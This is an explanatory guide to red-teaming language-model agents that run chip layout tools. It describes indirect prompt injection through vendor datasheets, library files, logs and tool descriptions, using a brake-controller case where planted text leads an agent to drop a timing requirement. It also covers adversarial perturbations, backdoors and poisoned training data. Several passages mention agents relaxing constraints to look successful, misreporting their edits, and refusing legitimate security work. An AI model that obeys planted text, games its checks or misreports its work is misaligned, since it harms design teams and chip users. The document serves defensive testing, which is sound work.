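# Red-teaming AI pipelines for chip physical design: testing for injected instructions before deployment

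## How AI is used in chip physical design, and how hidden inputs can steer it

Physical design is the stage of chipmaking that turns a circuit description into a layout a factory can manufacture. It begins with a netlist, the list of a circuit's components and the connections between them, and ends with tape-out, the release of the finished layout to the factory. Engineers do this work with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Some of that software now contains machine-learning models, and in the last few years research groups have added agents, which are language models that read files, write scripts and run the layout tools.

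All of these components use material that the design team did not produce. Memory blocks come from vendors, library files from the factory, and training data from whatever sources were available. An outsider who controls some of that material may be able to use it to steer the design. To test for this in advance, red teamers act as attackers with permission, try to make the system fail in a specified way, and record how often they succeed. Testing before deployment matters for chips because nobody can patch a layout once it has been manufactured.

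### From netlist to tape-out

Logic synthesis comes just before physical design and compiles hardware code into logic gates. OpenROAD is an open-source suite of layout tools that several of the agents below run. In its published flow, synthesis takes in the hardware code, an .sdc file with timing requirements such as the clock period, .lib files with the speed and power of each library cell, and .lef files with each cell's outline and pin positions. Synthesis then outputs a netlist and an .sdc file.

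*PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for layout agents, describes the steps that follow. For each step, the table lists the files that OpenROAD and OpenLane, a related open-source flow, pass on.

| Step | What happens | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Floorplanning and power | Engineers and tools fix the block's area, its pins, the positions of large ready-made blocks (macros) and the power grid | Design database (.odb) and .sdc |
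| Placement | Each small logic cell gets a legal position | Updated database and .sdc |
| Clock distribution | The tool builds a tree of buffers that carries the clock signal across the block | Updated database and .sdc |
| Routing | A global router plans rough paths, then a detailed router draws the wires | Routing guide, then a routed layout (.def) |
| Signoff | Tools extract the wires' electrical properties, recheck timing, check the shapes against the factory's rules and compare the layout with the netlist | Wire data (.spef) and check reports |
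| Tape-out | The team releases the layout | Final shapes (GDSII) |

Signoff is the final set of checks a layout must pass before it goes to the factory. In practice, engineers repeatedly return to earlier steps in the table because, as Li and colleagues point out, an early floorplan limits what placement and routing can achieve. After routing, they also make small local repairs, called engineering change orders, such as swapping in a larger cell or adding a buffer.

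Engineers control nearly all of this with text. They write scripts, mostly in a small command language called Tcl, and the parameters in those scripts determine the power grid, the placement and the clock. OpenROAD's tutorial processor keeps its settings in one text file and its timing requirements in another. The timing requirements stay in their own file later in the flow. To reload a design after the clock step, VLSIDA's *orfs walkthrough* loads a database file and a separate .sdc file. A timing requirement can therefore be lost from a design without any change to the layout.

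### Predictors, optimisers and agents

Predictors give early, fast estimates of results that the full flow would take hours to compute. A congestion predictor estimates where wires will crowd in a given placement. A hotspot detector scans small windows of the layout and flags shapes likely to print badly, such as two wires that would merge on the silicon. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares this sort of model to a consultant, who gives advice but has no authority to carry it out. The model affects the design only through what people or programs do with its score.

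Optimisers propose a piece of the design. The best-known is AlphaChip, Google's reinforcement-learning system for placing macros, which Google has used for its TPU processors. Zang and colleagues report that systems of this type often memorise the structure of particular netlists instead of learning a general policy. Programs that search for good tool settings, such as the target density of a placement, are also optimisers.

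Language-model agents run the physical design flow. *Agentic AI for Physical Design R&D* (Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, International Symposium on Physical Design, 2026) defines such an agent by four abilities: it interprets design goals in ordinary language, runs EDA tools and analyses their output, modifies the tools' configuration or source code, and repeats these steps in response to measured quality. The definition excludes ordinary scripts, because they follow a fixed procedure, and predictors, because they control nothing. The paper distinguishes flow-level agents, which treat the tools as black boxes and change only scripts and settings, from code-level agents, which rewrite the tools.

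One of their case studies, ORFS-agent, is a flow-level agent that tunes OpenROAD's settings. It reads the logs of earlier runs for warning signs, such as timeouts, rule violations and problems in the clock step. It then fits simple statistical models to see which settings matter and picks 25 configurations to try in parallel. It matched the layout quality of Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method, in about 40% fewer iterations. One lesson they draw is that reliable behaviour depends on tight integration with tool logs. This is sound engineering, but it creates a security risk because logs can repeat names and messages from the files the tools have just processed, so an agent that relies on logs also relies on text from whoever wrote those files.

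*AutoEDA* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) puts more structure between the model and the tools. A small language model turns the engineer's request into a typed specification. A server then validates the specification, clips out-of-range values, such as a placement density above 1.0, and fills in fixed templates to produce the Tcl script. The range check does not catch a clock period that is wrong but within the legal range.

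The distinction between agent and optimiser is already becoming less clear. A follow-up paper, *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer* (Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik, 2026), adds a category for agents that produce design artifacts directly. Its example agent places macros using a vision-language model and written floorplanning principles. On Ariane, an open processor design, the slowest signal path missed its deadline by 81 picoseconds with the agent's placement, compared with 88 for a human expert's and 144 and 154 for those of two commercial tools, though the commercial tools used less wire.

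It is harder to tell how much of this is used in industry. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Agentic AI*, most AI in design tools is still machine learning within tight control loops, and companies are unsure how much freedom to give agents. Zang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no language-model agent had yet taken an industrial chip to tape-out without human involvement.

*TOOLCAD* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same architecture to mechanical engineering. It wraps the modelling operations of FreeCAD, an open-source program for designing solid parts, as tools that a language model can call. After each call, the model receives FreeCAD's conflict alerts, constraint warnings and error messages, and adjusts its next step. *TOOLCAD* connects the model to FreeCAD through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and tools that AutoEDA also uses.

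### A brake controller with a bought-in memory

Suppose a supplier is laying out one block of a chip that controls an electric brake. The block needs memory, and the team buys it as a finished macro from another company, which is normal. OpenROAD's guide to adding a new manufacturing process describes the library files as part of a kit that generally comes from the factory or a third-party vendor.

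The memory comes with a datasheet and a set of library files, which enter the flow at different points. According to OpenLane's *Configuration Variables*, placement and routing use a purchased macro's .lef file, timing analysis uses its .lib file, and the GDS file, which contains the actual shapes, is added at tape-out.

An agent reads the datasheet and the library files, edits the flow scripts to fit the memory in, and runs OpenROAD. A congestion predictor ranks the resulting placements, and a hotspot detector screens the routed layout. An engineer reviews the reports.

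The attacker wants to remove one timing requirement without anyone noticing, such as the limit on how long a signal may take to travel from the memory to the logic that computes braking force. If the signal arrives too late for the clock edge, that logic uses a stale or wrong value, perhaps only when the chip is hot. A timing analyser checks a layout against the requirements it is given, so its report can show no violations once this requirement is gone. Other late checks may or may not catch the change.

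This is a goal that a program can check for. Let $C_0$ be the set of timing requirements that the team approved and $C_1$ the set in force at the final timing check. The attack on a requirement $c$ has succeeded if

$$c \in C_0, \quad c \notin C_1,$$

and no engineer authorised the removal. "In force" matters here, because a requirement can still stand in the .sdc file while an exception elsewhere in the scripts cancels it. A harmful change specified this precisely is a steered outcome.

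### Injected instructions, perturbations and backdoors

A hidden input is content that someone places in a system's data or training set to steer the system without its operator's knowledge. Its form depends on which component the attacker targets.

The obvious way to steer a language-model agent is with an injected instruction, which is text that the model receives as data but obeys as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes it in terms of a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. Let $X_e$ be the outside content and $M_a \subset X_e$ the part an attacker controls. The attack works when $M_a$ influences what the agent does, even though the attacker has no authority over the agent. In the brake controller example, the user is the layout engineer, $X_e$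 is everything the memory vendor delivered, and $M_a$ might be a single paragraph of the datasheet.

An attacker does not need access to the conversation between engineer and agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to be able to place content where the agent will look. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which concerns agents that operate computer networks, includes logs, runbooks and tool outputs among the carriers of injected instructions, and a layout agent reads close equivalents of all three. *AgentSys* (2026) adds that a user can unknowingly trigger the attack by asking the agent to fetch the wrong file, and that access to file systems and code execution makes the damage much worse than bad text.

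*LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) calls prompt injection in agents a fundamental architectural vulnerability. The usual explanation is that the model receives the engineer's request and the vendor's datasheet as one stream of text, and nothing in its architecture enforces a separation between them. The *Systematic Survey* cites an evaluation in which attacks on commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, succeeded 50 to 80% of the time. Those agents were writing software, so the figures do not transfer to layout agents, but they are still worrying because both kinds of agent edit scripts based on text they have just read.

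A false number in the vendor's files is a different problem from an injected instruction. If the .lib file understates the memory's delay, the timing analyser will give a wrong answer whether or not any AI is involved. An injected instruction has no effect on a conventional tool, because it works only on a system that can follow instructions in the text it reads.

Predictors do not take orders, so the attacker has to work on their inputs in another way. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a learned predictor give a wrong answer. Let $f$ be the hotspot detector and $x$ a piece of layout that really will print badly. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

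$$f(x+\delta) = \text{clean},$$

while $x+\delta$ still obeys the factory's geometric rules, still implements the same circuit and still prints badly. These side conditions are what make the problem harder than fooling an image classifier, where almost any pixel may change. Against the congestion predictor the attacker can get by with less. Its scores only rank placements, so an error slightly larger than the gap between two candidates is enough to put the worse one on top. Optimisers that take a netlist or a partial layout as input are open to the same kind of manipulation.

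A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It can sit in any trained component, such as the hotspot detector, the placement optimiser, or the language model inside the agent. Without the trigger, the component performs normally and passes ordinary accuracy tests. Hardware engineers also use "backdoor" and "Trojan" for malicious circuitry in the chip itself, but here "backdoor" refers to the model. Zang and colleagues list a supply-chain risk in which poisoned training data leads an agent to insert malicious logic. Judging by its title, the work they cite for this is about using language models to detect hardware Trojans, so it is weak support for the risk, which is plausible on other grounds.

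The agent is the most direct route for the attacker targeting the brake controller, because it is the only learned component that can edit the timing requirements. Manipulated inputs to a predictor could still do harm by causing it to recommend a poor placement or miss a printing defect.

### Open misuse and honest error

Two other failures can be mistaken for a hidden input. The first is a user who asks for something malicious. *HarmChip* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with 120 hardware threats and 360 prompts at each of two difficulty levels. The attacker is a rogue designer or an outside user of an AI design tool who words the request as routine engineering, such as by describing a Trojan as a power optimisation or an engineering change order. On the hard prompts, four of the sixteen models complied less than 10% of the time, and one, Devstral-2512, complied every time.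 Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 12.5% of the hard prompts and 44.2% of the easy ones. The exact ranking deserves some caution because one of the sixteen models also judged the answers, and six of them had helped select the prompts.

Wang and colleagues also found models refusing legitimate security work because the prompt contained a word like "Trojan". HarmChip measures refusal, which is of little use to the brake team because their engineer's request is reasonable. The planted text need not mention sabotage either, since engineers often relax timing requirements for good reasons. A model could score perfectly on HarmChip and still relax a timing requirement because of text planted in a datasheet.

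Honest error is harder to distinguish from an attack. Zang and colleagues give the example of a model that wires a clock signal to a reset pin without any adversary. In an example closer to the brake case, Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik warn that agents with poorly specified rewards may learn to relax constraints to look successful, which would produce the same outcome as the attack.

### Attack success rate

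The basic measurement in a red-team exercise is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the steered outcome occurs:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{trials with the steered outcome}}{\text{all trials}}$$

HarmChip reports a quantity of the same name, calculated as compliant answers divided by prompts, but the two numbers are not comparable. HarmChip counts a success when a judge model rates a piece of text as harmful and usable. An attack on the brake controller succeeds when a requirement is missing from $C_1$, which a program can check by comparing two sets, whatever the agent wrote about its intentions. If the agent says it will follow the planted text but then botches the edit, it has not produced the steered outcome.

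Agents also drop constraints by accident, so the attack success rate (ASR) needs to be compared with the rate of the same failure on clean files. For example, if the agent loses the memory's timing requirement in 9 of 100 runs with a doctored datasheet and in 2 of 100 runs with the original, the ASR is 9%, and the best estimate of the planted text's effect is 7 percentage points. If the agent also lost the requirement in 9 of the 100 clean runs, the test would provide no evidence of an injection weakness, although the agent would still have a serious problem.

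## Scoping the exercise: attackers, channels and outcomes to test for

Before it alters any files, a red team needs a written scope that specifies which attacker it will imitate, what material that attacker can change and what harm counts as a success. Without this scope, an attack success rate has no clear meaning. A 9% rate is much worse if the attacker can edit only one paragraph of a datasheet than if they can edit every file in the flow.

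### Channels into the pipeline

To find the channels, the team takes each learned component, lists everything it reads, and asks who could have written that material. For a layout pipeline the result looks roughly like this:

| Channel | Who can write to it | What reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and names in third-party circuits | The block's vendor, contractors, contributors to open-source designs | The agent, either directly or when a log repeats a name |
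| Library and layout files, including the factory's rule files | The factory, memory and cell vendors, anyone who can alter a delivery | The agent reads the text, the congestion predictor uses outlines and pins, and the hotspot detector reads shapes |
| Constraint files | The design team, and vendors who ship constraints with a block | The agent |
| Tool logs | The tools, which copy text from their inputs, and anyone who has compromised a tool | The agent |
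| Retrieved manuals | Tool and block vendors, staff who can edit the document store | The agent, when a search returns the passage |
| Tool descriptions | The developers of the server that connects the agent to its tools | The agent, usually at the start of a session |
| Drawings | Vendors, through datasheet figures and floorplan images | The agent, if its model accepts images |
| Training data | Authors of public code, dataset maintainers, model suppliers | Every trained component, before deployment |

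Tool logs belong on the list of channels to test because they repeat names from vendors' files. They are easy to overlook because no outsider has write access to them.

The risk from retrieved manuals depends on who maintains the document store. Paul Graykowski of Cadence, a large design-tool company, told Semiconductor Engineering that Cadence's assistant is safe because it draws on documentation from the company's own database. That reasoning fails once a customer adds vendor datasheets to the same store. Zang and colleagues describe agents that also retrieve old error logs, so vendor text in those logs could reappear in a later project that does not use the vendor's block.

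In systems that use the Model Context Protocol, such as AutoEDA and TOOLCAD, each tool comes with a short description that the model reads to learn what the tool does. Anyone who controls that description can add text to the agent's context in every session, whatever the engineer has asked for.

In *LIB-TRAP*, Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used library files for an attack that doesn't involve AI. They converted two existing cell libraries into malicious versions that hide Trojans from the chip's designers. The attack needs an accomplice at the factory to swap the dormant cells for active ones. An attacker who instead planted instructions in the same libraries for an AI agent to read would not need the accomplice, but the attack would work only if the agent obeyed.

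Attackers can also reach the agent through the programs it runs. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, traced the behaviour of ten open-source chip-design tools. All ten ran with ordinary user permissions. Magic, a layout editor, and Qrouter, a routing tool, accepted external Tcl scripts without validating them. The paper reports that 80% of the tools run external scripts or call other programs, but its table marks third-party calls or shell injection for only five of the ten, so the 80% figure is uncertain. An attacker who compromises one of these tools can put any text into the logs that the agent reads.

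Poisoned training data compromises a model before anyone runs the pipeline. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* describes RTL-Breaker, an attack in which planted examples caused a model to produce a Trojan or a slower adder when the prompt contained a rare keyword such as "robust".

### Attackers, by access and knowledge

The channel table lists who could write to each channel, and the scope then has to narrow this to attackers the red team can imitate. Five classes cover most cases:

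- A public contributor can write only to material open to everyone, such as an open-source circuit or a public dataset, and does not know which design teams will use it.
- A supplier delivers files for this particular project. The supplier knows the block it is selling and can often guess the tools, but never sees the agent.
- An informed supplier also has a working copy of the pipeline, or sees its responses, for example in logs that engineers attach to support requests. This attacker can develop an adaptive attack.
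- An insider can change the scripts, the tools or the agent's own instructions.
- A factory attacker changes the layout after tape-out.

If the pipeline uses OpenROAD and a publicly available language model, the team should assume an informed supplier, because anyone can download the flow and practice attacks on it. For a proprietary agent, this assumption may be pessimistic, but it is still a sensible starting point because full knowledge saves the red team time. The team can later repeat a successful attack with less information to see whether it still works.

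A separate research literature covers the factory attacker. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) considers attackers who tamper with submitted layout files, either remotely or as a single factory employee with file access. It excludes dishonest staff at the design house, compromised design tools and malicious third-party blocks, so it leaves out nearly everything in the channel table. It also limits its attacker to replacing one standard cell with another from the same library, on the grounds that no defence is practical against an essentially unrestricted attacker. Tests of an agent need a similar limit. If the scope lets the attacker edit every file, including the final timing requirements, the red team will succeed every time and learn nothing about the agent.

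In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for red-team specifications matched to levels of attacker, from persistent non-state groups (OC3) through leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) to highly resourced nation-states (OC5). Each specification would set the team's expertise, size, time, initial access and permitted tactics. They warn that vague guidance lets an organisation under-resource the exercise and still claim compliance. They write that no commercial red team can fully simulate an OC5 attacker, so they suggest compensating by giving the team insider credentials, physical access and full knowledge of the system.

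Their proposal is for AI companies protecting model weights, and it calls for specifications but doesn't supply a finished one. Three of the paper's authors also work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit if people follow the advice. The advice about stating resources still seems right. If a scope states that two people will work for four weeks, a reader has some idea of how much reassurance to take from a failed attack.

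### Outcomes, by severity

A steered outcome can be anything from a nuisance to a dangerous chip. A five-level scale keeps the two apart:

| Level | Outcome | Brake-controller example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wasted run: the team loses time, computing or licences, but no design file changes | The agent repeats a failing placement until its budget runs out |
| 2 | A poorer design that still meets every requirement | The congestion predictor ranks a worse placement first |
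| 3 | A harmful change that a check or a reviewer catches before tape-out | A timing requirement disappears, and a comparison with the approved set reveals it |
| 4 | A harmful change that passes every check before tape-out | The requirement disappears and every report is clean |
| 5 | A defect in manufactured silicon | The braking logic uses a stale value when the chip is hot |

Levels 3 and 4 can begin with the same edit by the agent, so the red team should record both the edit and the last check it passed. A responsible test cannot reach level 5, so level 4 is the worst result a red team can demonstrate. Level 4 is close to level 5 because the factory will build what it receives. The pass rule sets the acceptable rate at each level.

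Leaks of confidential files do not fit on this scale, since a stolen design can still work correctly. A team that cares about leaks should score them separately.

Hashmat and colleagues offer some evidence against spending all the time on level 4. They describe an attack as a path with five parts: a software supply-chain attack, the capability it gives the attacker, the attack on the chip design that this makes possible, the design stage, and the property harmed (confidentiality, integrity or availability). A program joined the parts wherever the literature supported each link, and produced 717 paths. The largest group, 216 paths, ended in hardware Trojans or backdoors. But when the researchers compared the paths with what they had observed in real tools, only 60 rated as highly feasible, and 32 of those involved abuse of access or disruption of systems.

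These are counts of combinations that a set of rules allows, and the team carried out only three of the attacks. A low rating also means thin evidence, which is different from proof that an attack would fail. Still, the method transfers well to an AI pipeline. Each line of a scope can be a tuple

$$t = \langle a, k, m, o \rangle,$$

with attacker $a$, channel $k$, learned component $m$ and steered outcome $o$. A line stays in only if $a$ can write to $k$, $m$ reads $k$, and $m$ has enough influence over the design to cause $o$.

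For the brake controller, this rule removes the line in which the memory vendor attacks the hotspot detector. The detector reads layout shapes and the vendor supplies some, but in the OpenLane flow the memory's detailed shapes join the layout only at tape-out, after the detector has screened the routed block. The vendor can influence the detector's input only indirectly, through the pin positions that the router has to reach. If the team later runs the detector on the merged layout, the line applies again.

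### SABLE, a published threat model from analog design

No red team appears to have published a report on a layout agent. The closest worked example comes from analog design, where engineers choose electrical values and transistor sizes for small circuits. *SABLE* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes a system that lets a cloud-hosted language model tune such circuits in Cadence's commercial tools without giving it access to the factory's confidential data. The model proposes numbers, local software checks and simulates them, and the model receives a filtered summary.

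The attacker in SABLE is the cloud provider. Li and Kim assume that it may log, study or train on everything it receives and may send back hostile tool calls, but does not break into the machine running the tools. The protected assets are the factory's transistor models, details of the manufacturing process, private cell names and circuit structure, identifiers such as user names and licence servers, and raw simulator data.

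They then list the attacks in tiers. The system blocks direct requests for confidential content (tier 1), code smuggled into tool arguments (tier 2) and confidential text that returns through the model's earlier reasoning (tier 3a). Data the provider keeps on its own servers (tier 3b) is out of scope because software on the customer's side cannot control it. The system only partly protects against leaks through timing or types of error message (tier 4).

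Most of the protection comes from lists of what the system permits. The model can change only named design variables, call only 28 approved functions and read only 20 kinds of operating-point value. A text filter removes factory names and file paths from everything else, but Li and Kim admit that an unfamiliar name can get past it.

Their red-team test found no leaks in eight fixed probes, two readings of real circuits and ten sessions in which another language model adapted its attack over eight turns. That is encouraging, but a system that leaked in one session out of ten would still show no leaks in ten sessions about 35% of the time. The leak detector also relied on planted markers and the filter's own patterns, so it could miss a real name that the filter had missed.

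SABLE protects secrets from the model's provider, whereas the brake team needs to protect a design from text supplied by a vendor, but one of Li and Kim's side experiments is directly relevant to the brake case. When they switched off the measurement that supplied part of the circuit's specification, the system reported a pass in two iterations instead of three, only because it no longer evaluated the missing part. This was a single run with a single model, but it shows the brake controller's failure on a small scale. Li and Kim's remedy is to record with each verdict which requirements the system evaluated. For the brake controller, that means saving $C_1$ with every result.

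### Testing the system as well as the model

SABLE's tests target the software around the model as well as the model's answers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes this as unusual, drawing on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional cybersecurity red-teaming. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none reported planning before the engagement, scanning the system or exploiting ordinary software. The cybersecurity papers covered more of those stages, but none included an attack on an AI component. The review covers published work, and companies' private exercises may be broader.

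They argue that real attackers use the weakest point in a system, whether or not it is a model. Components that are safe individually can also be dangerous together. An agent that sometimes acts on text planted in a datasheet is a modest problem, but it becomes a serious one when someone connects it to a script that can delete timing constraints. Good controls can also make a system safe even if its model is unreliable.

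For a layout pipeline, Sinha and colleagues have a strong case, because the harm happens in ordinary files and scripts. Their opponents argue that AI is different enough from software to need its own testers, disclosure centres and bug-bounty programmes, and that cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a young field. They are partly right, because a flaw in a language model often has no patch, and finding it takes skills that a network specialist may lack. But Sinha and colleagues accept those differences and want mixed teams, so the disagreement is about who organises the work.

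The cybersecurity practice they most want AI teams to adopt is structured threat modelling. The team writes down a specific attacker's goals, resources and usual methods, then prioritises the weaknesses that this attacker would probably use. They say one common mistake is to ignore an easier route to the attacker's goal.

In the brake controller case, the memory vendor could do harm more easily by putting a false delay in the .lib file than by injecting an instruction for the agent. The best reason to inject an instruction anyway is that it could affect more of the design. A false delay affects timing only on paths through the memory, while an agent that obeys the datasheet could change anything it has permission to edit, including requirements for blocks the vendor never touched. The red team should therefore test whether planted text can affect the rest of the design, and give less weight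 to harm the vendor could cause without it.

The same exercise shows the limits of a popular safeguard. William Wang, the chief executive of ChipAgents, told Semiconductor Engineering that an agent should have the same privileges as its user. That would keep the agent out of other projects but would not protect the timing requirements, because the layout engineer is allowed to edit them.

### Rules for running the exercise

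Sinha and colleagues recommend that the host and the red team agree on rules of engagement beforehand. The host sets the goals and threat profiles and gives the testers legal protection. The testers stay within the agreed bounds and follow the disclosure policy. A chip exercise also involves vendors, so the rules should name who will contact the memory company if the team finds a genuine flaw in that company's files.

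The model version, the agent's instructions, the tools, the scripts, the libraries and the document store all have to stay frozen throughout the exercise. If any of them changes partway through, the trials before and after the change are of different systems. Freezing the configuration is difficult with hosted models because the provider controls the endpoint. Li and Kim saw one model's result change within five days because of the endpoint alone.

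Every trial should start from a fresh copy of the design and tools. Li and Kim gave each run its own copy of the results directory so that one model's measurements could not contaminate another's. Red teams also need separate copies because a doctored library that got into the real project would turn the test into an attack. Licences for commercial tools should come from a separate pool, or a runaway agent could use up those the production team needs.

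The test network should have no live connection to a factory or vendor. A dummy upload page can replace the factory's, and a local mailbox can replace vendor support. Hashmat and colleagues traced ten open-source tools during fairly simple runs, and none opened a network connection. An isolated network should therefore not interfere with a basic OpenROAD flow, and any attempt to connect outwards deserves investigation. If the red team uses a cloud-hosted model to write its attacks, that is also an outside connection, and the factory's confidentiality agreement may forbid sending it the library files.

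These precautions are not excessive: in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured security tests.

The scope should also list conditions that end a trial automatically. SABLE's stopping conditions include success, running out of iterations, repeating the same failing values and breaking the required message format twice. A red team needs those and some stricter ones, such as any traffic that leaves the test network or any write outside the trial's own copy. After a breach of containment, the whole exercise should stop until someone finds the cause.

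The parties also need to agree on how findings will be fixed and retested. Gekker and colleagues give the example of two weeks for urgent fixes and four for high-priority ones, followed by a retest. A chip team should set these deadlines by counting back from tape-out. It should also decide whether to tell the reviewing engineer about the test, because an engineer who expects planted errors will read the reports more carefully than usual.

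### A one-page scope for the brake controller

The staffing and time limits here are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System under test | One frozen version of the agent, the OpenROAD flow, the congestion predictor and the engineer's review |
| Engineer's request | Fit the purchased memory into the block and run the flow through signoff |
| Attacker | An informed supplier: the memory vendor, or someone who controls its deliveries, with a working copy of the pipeline |
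| Channels the red team may edit | Datasheet text and drawings, names and comments in the .lib and .lef files, pin positions, constraints shipped with the memory |
| Channels it may influence indirectly | Tool logs, and passages that the agent retrieves from the datasheet |
| Main steered outcome | A requirement in $C_0$ is missing from $C_1$ and no engineer authorised the removal |
| Other steered outcomes | The predictor ranks first a placement that routes measurably worse than another candidate; the agent uses up its budget without a layout |
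| Comparison | The same request with the vendor's original files |
| Record for each trial | The files supplied, the agent's edits, $C_1$, the last check passed and the severity level |
| Containment | Fresh copies, separate licences, no outside network, a dummy factory upload page |
| Stop conditions | Outside traffic, a write beyond the trial's copy, or 12 hours of running time |
| Effort | Two testers for four weeks, one with experience of physical design |

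Building the individual test scenarios is a separate job. The scope excludes several real dangers, and the team should state why so that nobody mistakes an untested risk for a small one.

Poisoned training data needs its own exercise because the red team would have to train or inspect models, not just edit a vendor's files. The memory's detailed shapes are out of scope as long as they are never fed to the hotspot detector. Leaks of confidential data are out because the main concern here is sabotage, although a team using a cloud-hosted agent would probably want to include them. Insiders, compromised tools and attacks at the factory can all damage the chip without deceiving a learned component, so they belong to the company's wider security programme. The false delay in the .lib file is out for the same reason. This is the most uncomfortable omission, because a false delay may be a dishonest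 vendor's easiest attack. The team should assign it to whoever checks incoming libraries and name that person in the scope.

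## Building injection tests for agents that run design tools

The scope for the brake controller lists an attacker, the files that attacker can change, and the harm to look for. The red team turns each line of the scope into a test that it can run many times and score the same way, so that it can measure how often an attack works. Each test needs a legitimate design task, a place where the attacker could plausibly write, a goal for the attacker, and a program that checks the finished files for the result the attacker wanted.

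### AgentDojo's format

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) established this format for office assistants. It simulates four workplaces: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains data, such as emails, files or account balances, that the agent's tools can read and change. The attack fills placeholders in some of the stored text. The user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill, and the injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending money to a different account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same workplace turned 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks into 629 tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900.

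Two short functions score each run. One uses the agent's answer and the changes in state to check whether the agent did what the user wanted, and the other checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose ordinary code over a language model judge because a planted instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

For each user task, AgentDojo records a sequence of tool calls that solves it. This sequence shows where to put the placeholder for injected text, since an injection in a file the agent never opens tests nothing. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal directly, as a user request. If the agent can't complete that request, a failed injection isn't evidence that it resisted.

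Chip teams should take that last check seriously, because layout agents still fail at many legitimate tasks. In the 2024 experiments, more capable models were easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often accepted the planted instruction but failed to carry it out. One travel attack, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal data, never succeeded, and the agent often did only one of the two. Those models are now outdated, but a red team can still mistake an agent's failure to complete an attack for resistance to it.

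None of AgentDojo's four workplaces resembles a layout flow. The nearest extension is *agentdojo inspect*. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page, the US AI Safety Institute extended the benchmark during a joint red-teaming exercise with its UK counterpart. The extension adds a terminal environment and tests for remote code execution. An agent that runs OpenROAD also works from a terminal, but running an attacker's program is a different harm from losing a timing requirement.

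### When following the datasheet is legitimate

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that the same sentence can be an attack or a proper instruction depending on what the user asked for. Suppose a document contains a request to send the finished report to an address. An agent asked to summarise the document should treat the request as content, while an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions should send the report.

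Engineers want the agent to follow some of the guidance in a vendor's datasheet, such as how to connect the memory's power pins, so the red team can't count every instance of following the datasheet as a failure. Before testing, the team has to write down what the agent may take from the datasheet and what needs an engineer's approval. For the brake controller, any change to an approved timing requirement needs approval.

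If the production agent has that rule in its standing instructions, the tested agent should have it too. Adding it only for the test would make the agent look safer than it is.

### Scoring from the design files

An agent's closing message is poor evidence of what happened to the design. An agent that obeyed the planted text may leave the change out of its summary, or it may describe a change it failed to make. The record of its commands can also be misleading. If the agent deletes a requirement from one .sdc file and the flow later reloads another copy, the requirement still applies to the finished layout.

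The score should therefore come from the files that the flow passes to signoff and tape-out. The command record is also worth keeping because it shows failed attempts. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which covers 13 models on AgentDojo, determines success from both the final state and the trace of tool calls.

With both kinds of evidence, the red team can separate four results:

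| Result | Final design files | Command record and closing message |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | The requirement is still in force | The agent read the planted text but neither acted on it nor mentioned it |
| Reported | The requirement is still in force | The agent did not act on the text and warned the engineer about it |
| Attempted | The requirement is still in force | The agent issued a command to remove or weaken it, but the command failed or a later step undid it |
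| Completed | The requirement is gone or weaker, and no engineer authorised this | Anything |

Only completed attacks count towards the attack success rate. The team should report attempts separately, because some fail only due to a misspelled command that the next version of the model may spell correctly. If an agent makes the injected change, undoes it and then warns the engineer, the team should record an attempt and note the warning.

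Sometimes the agent never reads the planted text. The attack success rate covers all trials, so those runs stay in the denominator, but the team should also report how many there were. If the agent skips the datasheet in half the runs, a low rate mostly reflects how often it read the datasheet.

Chang and colleagues also recommend labeling an attack by what the attacker intended and reporting separately what the agent did. An attack meant to leave the layout otherwise intact keeps that label even if the agent wrecks the layout while trying to obey.

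### Clean twins

Each attacked run needs a control run with the same request, model, tools and files, but with a harmless passage in place of the injected one. The two passages should be about the same length and on the same subject. Otherwise, differences between the runs could come partly from the datasheet being longer or stranger.

The team uses the twin to measure how often the agent loses requirements by accident, and compares that rate with the attack success rate. The twin also measures ordinary performance, which matters because an agent that refuses to edit any script would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that many score only safety, so such an agent could do well on them.

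AgentDojo avoids the problem by reporting both the share of user tasks solved without an attack and the share solved under attack with no harmful side effects. In the 2024 experiments, the second share was 10 to 25 percentage points lower than the first for most models. For a layout team, some of that loss would mean wasted runs and poorer designs, the two lowest levels of the severity scale, even when the attacker failed to achieve the main goal.

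Finally, the twin measures false alarms:

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{clean trials in which the agent reports planted text}}{\text{all clean trials}}$$

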